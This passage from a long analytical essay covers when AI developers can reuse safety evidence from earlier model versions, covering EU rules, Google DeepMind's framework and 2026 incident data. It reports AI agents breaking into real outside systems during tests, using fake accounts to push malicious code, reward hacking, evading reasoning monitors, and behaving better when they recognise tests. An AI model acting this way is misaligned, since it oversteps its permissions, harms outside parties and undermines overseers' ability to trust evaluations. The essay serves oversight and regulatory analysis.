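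The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may become more careful if it thinks someone is watching, or less careful if nothing seems to be at stake. In some of the break-ins of 2026, Claude models treated real outside systems as part of a simulation. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped a choice but gives almost no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

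According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after an incident during an AISI evaluation. The two organizations disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being tested. The newer models' low rates of misbehavior are a reasonable starting point for the next version if training explains them, but may be very weak evidence about real use if test awareness does.

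OpenAI's comparison has the same weakness. In its written reasoning, Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested, according to Transformer. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before release, concluded that this limited what its tests could show. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognize tests even more often than it mentions them. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when instructed to, although it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Monitoring in real use could have helped to check the comparison, but it may be becoming less reliable along with the tests.

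The choice of scenarios can also favour newer models. Anthropic warns that its researchers often adjust audit scenarios to the models they are working with, so a lower failure rate in another model may only mean that nobody has found the version of the scenario in which it fails. OpenAI built its test around a failure that had already happened, which almost guarantees a high failure rate for the model that failed. Later models will therefore tend to look better even without any general improvement.

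Models' ability to recognize tests also weakens arguments based on a long clean record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The other three concern deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. In September, Anthropic relied on the same report when it judged the misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 to be low.

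Four arguments give more support than one, but these four are not independent. If models can hide misalignment in tests, the clean results for the earlier models and the current one could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists undetected test awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale.

### Where borrowing looks sounder

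The case for borrowing evidence from an earlier version is better if the developer keeps the same weights and changes only the system prompt. Old evidence on whether the model can explain how to make a particular toxin, for example, should mostly carry over because its knowledge is unchanged, but evidence on whether it will do so when asked may not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that updating the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's chat site, largely dealt with some safety regressions. Customers who use the same model with their own system prompt don't get that protection.

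In Siren, a prompt that described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%, depending on the model. An assessor could borrow this reduction for a new model even without a good prediction of how often that model would make such attempts without the prompt. Similarly, the FDA prefers borrowing a randomised comparison to borrowing the result of a single group.

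Anthropic appears to have tested the prompt on six models. A rough calculation from the range of their results suggests that the prompt would reduce a seventh model's attempts by between 35% and 98%, assuming the spread is known. If the spread is uncertain, the interval widens to just include no reduction. Even this wider interval is far more informative than a prediction of 0.1–95%, but the six models are close relatives and may not represent a more heavily retrained successor.

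An external filter is a separate program, so evidence about how well it works can still apply after the model changes. If the model produces harmful answers at rate h and the filter misses a share m of them, users receive harmful answers at rate h × m. For example, if the filter misses 10% and the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 4% with a new model, the rate that reaches users rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The assessor can borrow the filter's miss rate from earlier versions but has to measure the new model's rate of harmful answers. The assessor should also run a sample of those answers through the filter, in case the new model phrases them in ways the filter doesn't recognise.

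Two model versions also need the same filter for their safety results to be pooled. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which could be true if most of the requests that are no longer blocked were false alarms. But that claim needs new evidence, because the old filter's results don't show which requests the new one lets through. The system card for Opus 5.5 describes its cyber safeguards as enforcing the same policy as those on Opus 5, but safeguards that enforce the same policy can still differ in how well they catch violations.

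Borrowing also looks sounder for a narrow outcome that the developer has measured the same way across several closely related models. On Siren's strictest measure, the 5.5 family and Mythos 5.2, apparently four models, had rates between 0.6% and 1.6%. This range suggests a spread of about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, compared with 2.1 in the earlier calculation. The 95% interval for a fifth model of the same kind would be roughly 0.2–5%, even allowing for uncertainty about the spread.

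Choosing these four after seeing their results makes them look more alike than a group chosen in advance would. The assessor needs a reason to group the next model with them rather than with Mythos 5, ideally the developer's confirmation that it received the same training on boundaries. Test recognition could also have lowered all four rates together. The narrow interval would then predict the next test result well but behaviour in real use poorly.

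### Data that would settle the question

Much of the uncertainty comes from having so few versions with comparable measurements. With ten versions, a 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, far narrower than with two or three. Developers release models quickly enough to have ten comparable measurements within a few years, but only if they run the same test on each model. When they improve a test, they also need to run the new test on older models, so they must keep those models available after retirement.

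AISI has already run a small study of this kind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research during simulated work at an AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment, and whether they tended to do so. Three of the four were Claude models, including one that Anthropic had not yet released. Publishing both sets of results for each version would let an assessor check whether a fall in misbehaviour coincided with a rise in recognising evaluations.

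Developers could also report misbehaviour separately for scenarios in which they found no sign of test awareness. If that rate fell as steeply as the overall rate, improved training would be a more likely explanation than test awareness, although models might still be aware without showing it. Records from real use would help more, and Anthropic already monitors some of its models' work. For harms common enough to appear in such records, developers could check whether versions rank the same in real use as in tests.

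Before testing a new version, the developer could also record the interval that earlier versions' results imply for each outcome. After enough releases, an assessor could count how often the measured rate fell inside the interval. If 95% intervals for refusing surveillance requests contained the result 19 times out of 20, the assessor would have evidence that borrowing from earlier versions works for that outcome. If they contained it only 12 times, the assessor would know to widen the intervals or rely on new tests alone.

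## Rules that let AI developers reuse earlier evidence

The EU and at least one AI developer have written rules for when a developer can rely on an older model's safety assessment for a new model. Neither set of rules uses a statistical model. The EU's rule is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act.

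The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones on the EU market. Under Appendix 2, a developer has fewer duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on an earlier draft, Hugging Face welcomed a measure to avoid duplicated work on models derived from others.

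Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, much as the FDA's engineers judge a device one outcome at a time. Every developer has to consider any systemic risks it identifies, as well as four specified ones: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A new model could therefore qualify on CBRN risk but not on cyberattack risk.

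### What makes a safe reference model

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer has fully assessed the model, judged its systemic risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared meets this condition without a full assessment.
2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
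3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A competitor's model can also serve as the reference if the developer has everything needed to assess it fully, including the weights. Few developers have that much access to a competitor's model, so the reference will usually be one of their own.

The exception for older models has a weakness similar to that of 510(k) chains, whose first device may never have had a modern trial. The exception should matter less over time, because a new model must be no more capable than its reference, and most of the newest models are more capable than those of mid-2025.

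### When a new model is similar enough

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on light-weight benchmarks of both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
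3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty, such as from measurement errors or gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. This margin makes the test stricter, while the negligible margin loosens it, and the Code gives no figure for either.

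Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference, and the developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks. The new model is about equally likely to score higher or lower on each, so if it passes only by scoring no higher on any of them, it passes 0.1% of the time. If the developer ignores increases of up to one standard error, it passes 18% of the time, and with two standard errors, 79%. But on a benchmark of 500 questions that both models answer about half right, two standard errors are about six percentage points, which is not negligible. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 20,000 questions.

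Real comparisons are somewhat easier, because results on different benchmarks tend to be correlated and developers can compare the models question by question. A safety margin that requires the new model to score clearly below the reference makes them harder again. An equally capable model will usually fail, so the rule will mostly help clearly weaker models.

### What the status spares the developer

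Reusing earlier evidence saves developers the most work on independent testing. Developers normally must let qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless they search for suitable evaluators and find none. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
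|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Waived for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the model's report | Waived |
| Public summary of the company's safety framework | Waived if all the company's models qualify |
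| The developer's own risk assessment and monitoring | Still required |
| Report to the AI Office, including reasons for claiming the status | Still required |

The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before claiming the status. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 working days late. It has to send an interim report first, but this doesn't have to justify the status.

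A separate rule, Measure 1.2, lets developers reuse the parts of "the model's previous" assessments that are still appropriate. This covers earlier assessments of the same model, not of its predecessor. But the Code also says one model can have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes. How much a developer can reuse may therefore depend on whether it treats an update as a new model or a new version of the old one. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case for the model's safety, the developer has to complete a full assessment before releasing the change.

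If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do everything it had skipped. GPT-5.3 Chat was available for just over five months, so a company could retire a model like it before the deadline without any outside evaluator having tested it. Outsiders could also lose access to the reference model when it is retired, without gaining access to the model that relies on it, because the duty to give them access lasts only while a model is on the market.

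### A one-sided test

The benchmark condition makes most sense when the reference model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. If the reference model can't help a novice make a toxin, a less capable model very probably can't either. But if the reference model has the ability and is safe only because it refuses or a filter blocks its answers, a weaker model without those safeguards could be more dangerous. The developer can't tell this from benchmark scores, so it has to compare the safeguards as well.

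Smaller models that a company releases alongside its flagship are natural candidates. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards. A more capable successor to Opus would rarely qualify. That limit is sensible because the rule removes outside testing, but developers can then seldom reuse evidence for the models whose risks are hardest to judge.

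The rule in Appendix 2 also doesn't allow partial weight for an old model's results, whereas a power prior could count them at a quarter or half weight. Under the rule, the developer either skips external evaluation for a risk or doesn't, and a small difference in benchmark scores can decide which.

Even when an AI model doesn't qualify for formal reuse of earlier evidence, developers have to consider relevant information about similar models when they identify risks. They may express their risk estimates as probability distributions. A hierarchical model could produce one, but the Code doesn't specify how much evidence from older models should influence it.

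Appendix 2 handles chains of small changes better than the 510(k) route. If a model skipped external evaluation by claiming the status, it hasn't completed the full assessment, so it apparently can't serve as the reference for the next model. If the developer has to compare every version with the same fully assessed model, small increases in risk can't add up over ten versions as they did in the earlier example. The developer can switch to a more capable reference model only after fully assessing it and judging its risks acceptable.

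### Changes in behaviour

The required benchmarks measure what a model can do, so a change in what it tends to do matters only under the third condition, and only if the developer knows about it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so under a rule like this one it would have had no measured difference to report.

The developer must still run its own evaluations of the new model, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal a change that the benchmarks miss. But the status removes the duty to involve outside evaluators, who are the most likely to notice that the developer has left out an important test.

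Even the developer's own behavioural tests can miss misbehaviour that is rare or that the model avoids when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a *model card* summarising that model's design and test results, reports that the model could tell when it was in a test environment but couldn't bypass the restrictions there.

Light benchmarks are therefore a reasonable first check for harms that require rare expertise, but a poor one for loss of control, which also depends on how a model tends to behave. Repeating all the reference model's behavioural tests would be safer for that risk.

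### Google DeepMind's threshold for a new assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows larger increases in capability than the EU rule. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company normally tests how close the model is to several *critical capability levels*. At these levels, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An *alert threshold* is meant to warn staff that a model may reach one of these levels before the next assessment. For some risks, the framework also sets lower *tracked capability levels* for significant but less severe harm.

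Google DeepMind requires another full assessment of a later version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To check this, staff compare versions after a round of post-training by looking at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores. They may also run light versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

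The EU rule compares a new model with an old one, whereas Google DeepMind's framework ultimately considers how far a model is from a fixed danger level. The company can therefore reuse old results for a much more capable successor if the predecessor was far enough below that level. This is reasonable if the distance has been measured well. But the framework doesn't give a numerical definition of a material increase in capabilities. It also requires a new assessment only when capabilities rise, so a change in behaviour alone wouldn't trigger one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

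Other developers have also limited how often they produce new safety evidence. Anthropic reused an existing risk report for Opus 5.5. In 2025, OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company didn't consider it a frontier model, according to Fortune.

### Gemini cards that rely on older models

Google's practice over four Gemini models shows how such a threshold works.

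| New model | Results reused from | Tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Content safety |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Content safety, cyber capabilities |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | None | Content safety, all the framework's risk areas |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Content safety |

The simplest case is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. The company reasons that Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no critical level, so "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". This reasoning is close to the EU's one-sided test.

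Reusing earlier evidence is harder to justify for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as the most generally capable model at the time, but the newer model beat it on all ten performance results listed for both. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%. An increase that large would be hard to dismiss as minor under the EU rule.

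Google DeepMind argued that the gains were in coding and agentic tasks, and that capabilities had not materially increased in the framework's risk areas. That may be true of biological weapons, since better programming doesn't necessarily help anyone make one. But the framework also covers machine-learning research, and the new model scored 64% on a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the card why this increase was immaterial.

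The company ran extra cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold in that area, and it found that Gemini 3.6 Flash was still below the critical level. It reused earlier results where it thought the safety margin was wide and tested again where the margin was narrower.

A month later, the full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash found that it had reached the alert thresholds for both cyber and CBRN risks, but no tracked or critical level. Some experts had obtained accurate, usable information on every stage of both CBRN scenarios tested, but average scores were modest, and experts had to steer the model to get certain details. The July card had mentioned an earlier alert only for cyber. The published results don't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash was the first of these models to cross the CBRN alert threshold or Gemini 3.6 Flash had already crossed it, because Google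 DeepMind had inferred the older model's CBRN risk from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) then relied on the August results. It states that the new model has no material increase in the risk areas and is "also unlikely to reach any T/CCLs" (tracked or critical capability levels). The September card gives no new cyber or CBRN results, even though the reference model had just reached two alert thresholds, which left less room for error than in July.

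The new tests it does report cover everyday content safety. Results on ordinary text improved by 0.4 percentage points, but multilingual results worsened by 5.4 points. After a manual review, Google DeepMind concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Even so, the model's safety behaviour seems to have changed, although the company considered its abilities no more dangerous.

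Google DeepMind avoided long chains of comparisons in these cases. It built Gemini 3.6 Flash from Gemini 3.5 Flash but compared the new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had assessed directly. It also assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash in full, although a Google spokesperson had told the press in 2025 that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic quoted by Fortune had warned that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model.

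### Use and enforcement of the EU rule

No developer appears to have publicly claimed the EU status, and the model cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash don't mention it. Companies may still be using it without saying so publicly, since they have to explain their reasons only to the AI Office, and the status removes the duty to publish a summary of the model's report. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in a template for company safety frameworks.

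The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions.

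Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received requests.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered external evaluation, security and monitoring of how people use the models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). External evaluation is the main duty that Appendix 2 waives, so the answers could reveal whether companies have relied on the appendix. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).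 By early December, there were no public reports of a fine or of any decision about Appendix 2.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Claims that one model is similarly safe to another would be good to check first, because the AI Office could request access to both models and run the same tests on each.

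## Treating a harm in one AI model as a warning about others

The EU Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's framework let good results on one model count in favour of another. Bad results on one model ought to count against another too. The Code has developers consider information about similar models, but it doesn't specify how similar two models must be for a harm in one to be a warning about the other.

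The FDA's advisers defined their class of antidepressants by use. For AI there are more candidates, and the best choice depends on what caused the harm:

- one lineage, if the cause lies in a developer's own data or training
- all models trained by a similar method, if the method itself teaches the bad behaviour
- all products with one use, such as companion chatbots, if the harm comes from how people use them
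- all models run under the same conditions, if those conditions would lead most models to do harm

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Models | Who ran the test | Why the models could reach the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
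| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Google's Gemini models | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI allowed it |
| An internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | The agents broke out |

The incidents in the first four rows seem to come from a fault at one testing firm. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold reports that Meta's spokesperson blamed the firm's error. Google later confirmed a similar case. In several of these tests, the fictional target also had the same name, or nearly the same name, as a real company.

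The last two rows don't fit that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In each of Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, one agent worked alone on its assigned task.

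Some conditions recurred across testers. Developers and testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of OpenAI's agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and in one of Anthropic's incidents the task became impossible partway through. AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, and Anthropic's prompts didn't state which systems were off limits.

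### Models or test arrangements

A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet but not what it did there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into three kinds: system-related, such as training data; contextual, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email; and cognitive, such as misunderstanding a request. The break-ins seem to have had causes of all three kinds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments that help separate these causes.

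In some experiments, Anthropic kept the situation fixed and changed the model. It had other models choose the next step at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. At a decision point from another incident, though, Opus 5 almost never held back, and the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. The models clearly differ, but no single ranking describes them.

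Other experiments kept the model fixed and changed the situation. Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's system in about 69% of re-runs. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

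The test arrangements and the models therefore seem to form two overlapping classes that call for different warnings. A warning about the arrangements should reach everyone who tests capable models without safeguards, whichever models they use. Checking isolation and stating the limits of a task take little effort, so even a modest probability of preventing a break-in justifies the warning. Anthropic issued something close to this warning on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other developers to review their own tests.

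### Evidence for a class of models

A warning about the models has to meet the criteria for a class effect. To measure consistency, Anthropic built a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. An automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
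|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |

All eight models showed the tendency, and the finding doesn't depend on Mythos 5. The spread between models is about 1.0 on the log-odds scale. If a ninth Claude model were exchangeable with these eight, the 95% interval for its rate would run from 3% to 86%, or from 8% to 56% with Mythos 5 left out. So a new Claude model would very probably share the tendency, which is enough for a warning, but the interval is far too wide for an estimate of risk. The table covers only one company's models, so it is not evidence about other developers' models.

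The best evidence for a wider class comes from training. Anthropic had trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to *reward hack*, or earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table did so in any run. Anthropic also gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more training on accepting limits. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

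These results resemble a dose-response relationship, since more of the suspected cause brought more harm and more of the suspected remedy brought less biased reasoning. They suggest treating all models whose training rewards cheating as one class, regardless of developer. To apply that definition, an outside assessor would need to know how each developer trains its models, and developers rarely publish enough detail.

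Part of the problem was specific to Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version with early forms of the training on limits and one without. Employees found the version without it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now considers the release a mistake, though it hasn't found a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. A harm can therefore appear across a class of models and still be much worse in one of them for a reason the others don't share.

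Mythos 5.1 could be exempt, at most, from a warning about trying to leave the sandbox. It never tried to do so in another set of simulated tasks, while the other seven models did in 15–70% of runs. But it took severely harmful actions in a third of the runs in the table.

Google made a similar case for Gemini. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, quotes a Google vice president who said "the model acted appropriately", because it took no information from any of the three companies it had entered. Gemini apparently stopped after identifying these as the wrong systems. This limited the damage, but the models had already gained access without permission. Stopping in all three cases is also consistent with a true stopping rate as low as 37%. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after identifying its target as real, but it did so only about 5% of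 the time when Anthropic re-ran that moment.

Google's case also shows how a missing report can be mistaken for a clean record. The break-ins happened in May, and Google learned of them at the end of July but judged that it didn't have to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). They became public in September. An assessor who compared developers by their public incidents in August would have counted Gemini as an exception.

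### Companion chatbots

For chatbots, legislators have defined the class by use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. It applies whichever model the chatbot runs on. Operators must tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is close to a class warning on a drug. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York has required such a procedure since November 2025.

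The US Federal Trade Commission also looked at the product type as a whole. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. Courts, by contrast, consider one product at a time. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most claims proceed in a lawsuit against Character.AI's maker over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide.

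The evidence consists mainly of individual cases. They are more informative than most reports of drug reactions, because a chat log records exactly what the chatbot wrote. But there is no placebo group to show what would have happened without the chatbot. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare use with no use. Heavier users were lonelier, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this doesn't establish that heavier use caused loneliness.

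User numbers can't show whether chatbots affect suicide rates either. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in distress. If suicide among the 800 million users matches the global average rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A collection of individual cases could not reveal a 1% increase, which would be about 700 more deaths, or a decrease of the same size.

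Chatbots from different companies could plausibly cause harm in the same way. They can agree with users too readily, as the flattering GPT-4o update did, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Families have also reported similar harms from more than one company's product. This seems enough to justify a notice and a crisis procedure, which inconvenience users little. Banning the products for a whole age group would need better evidence, because a ban would also take away any benefit those users get from them.

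### What a decision like that of 2004 would need

In 2004 the FDA could obtain trial records from the makers of nine drugs, have specialists reclassify the events by one standard, compare the event rates with those on placebo, and order the same warning for every product. Most of these steps have no equivalent for AI.

There is no agreed way to count AI incidents. The OECD's public incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has two entries that apparently describe the same Meta break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access by Major AI Models* (2026) combines the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in one entry. Anthropic counts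 four incidents, but one of them consisted of four separate runs, so a count of seven would be equally defensible.

The number of opportunities for harm is even less clear. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six runs with a break-in, or one in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven, or one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither measures how often models broke in when they had the chance.

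Comparisons between developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another developer's models. If AISI ran the other models eight or nine times as often, the rates were about the same.

Outsiders can examine individual records only if a developer agrees. METR worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents. METR could therefore see records from two developers, but only under separate agreements, and it cannot demand the same data from Meta or Google.

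No single body can order the same warning for all models. The EU's AI Office can require safeguards only for models on the EU market, and California's chatbot law protects only Californians.

### Reporting duties and shared tests

Existing reporting laws would have missed much of this. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of these reports. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the test break-ins may well fall outside it. Developers that signed the EU Code have to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

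*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Neither proposal would show how often harm occurs unless developers also reported how many comparable runs ended without it.

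Shared tests could supply that figure sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic has published a version of the software it uses for simulated audits. If every developer ran the same scenarios the same number of times, an assessor could fit a hierarchical model to the whole industry's results and estimate the spread between companies as well as within one. Developers would then be counting the same events, although models might still recognise the tests.

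### The case against class warnings

As with drugs, a uniform warning can penalise a safer developer and weaken the incentive to improve. Sonnet 5 took severely harmful actions in 12% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%, and the same label on both would hide that difference. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18, but a notice required of every companion chatbot does not reflect that change.

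Warning only about products with known incidents is worse, because it penalises the developers that look hardest for them. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and so escaped the warning. A class warning removes that advantage. Regulators could preserve the incentive to improve by publishing each model's rate of the harm on a shared test alongside the warning.

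Developers also need a realistic way to get a class warning removed from their products. The drug trials that led regulators to lift class warnings took years, and by then a developer would have retired the AI model. An exemption for a tested safeguard would last longer. The FDA did something similar for asthma inhalers that contained a steroid. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks in its public products would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. A regulator could exempt products with such a safeguard from a warning about break-ins, as long as the developer checks that the safeguard still works on each new model.
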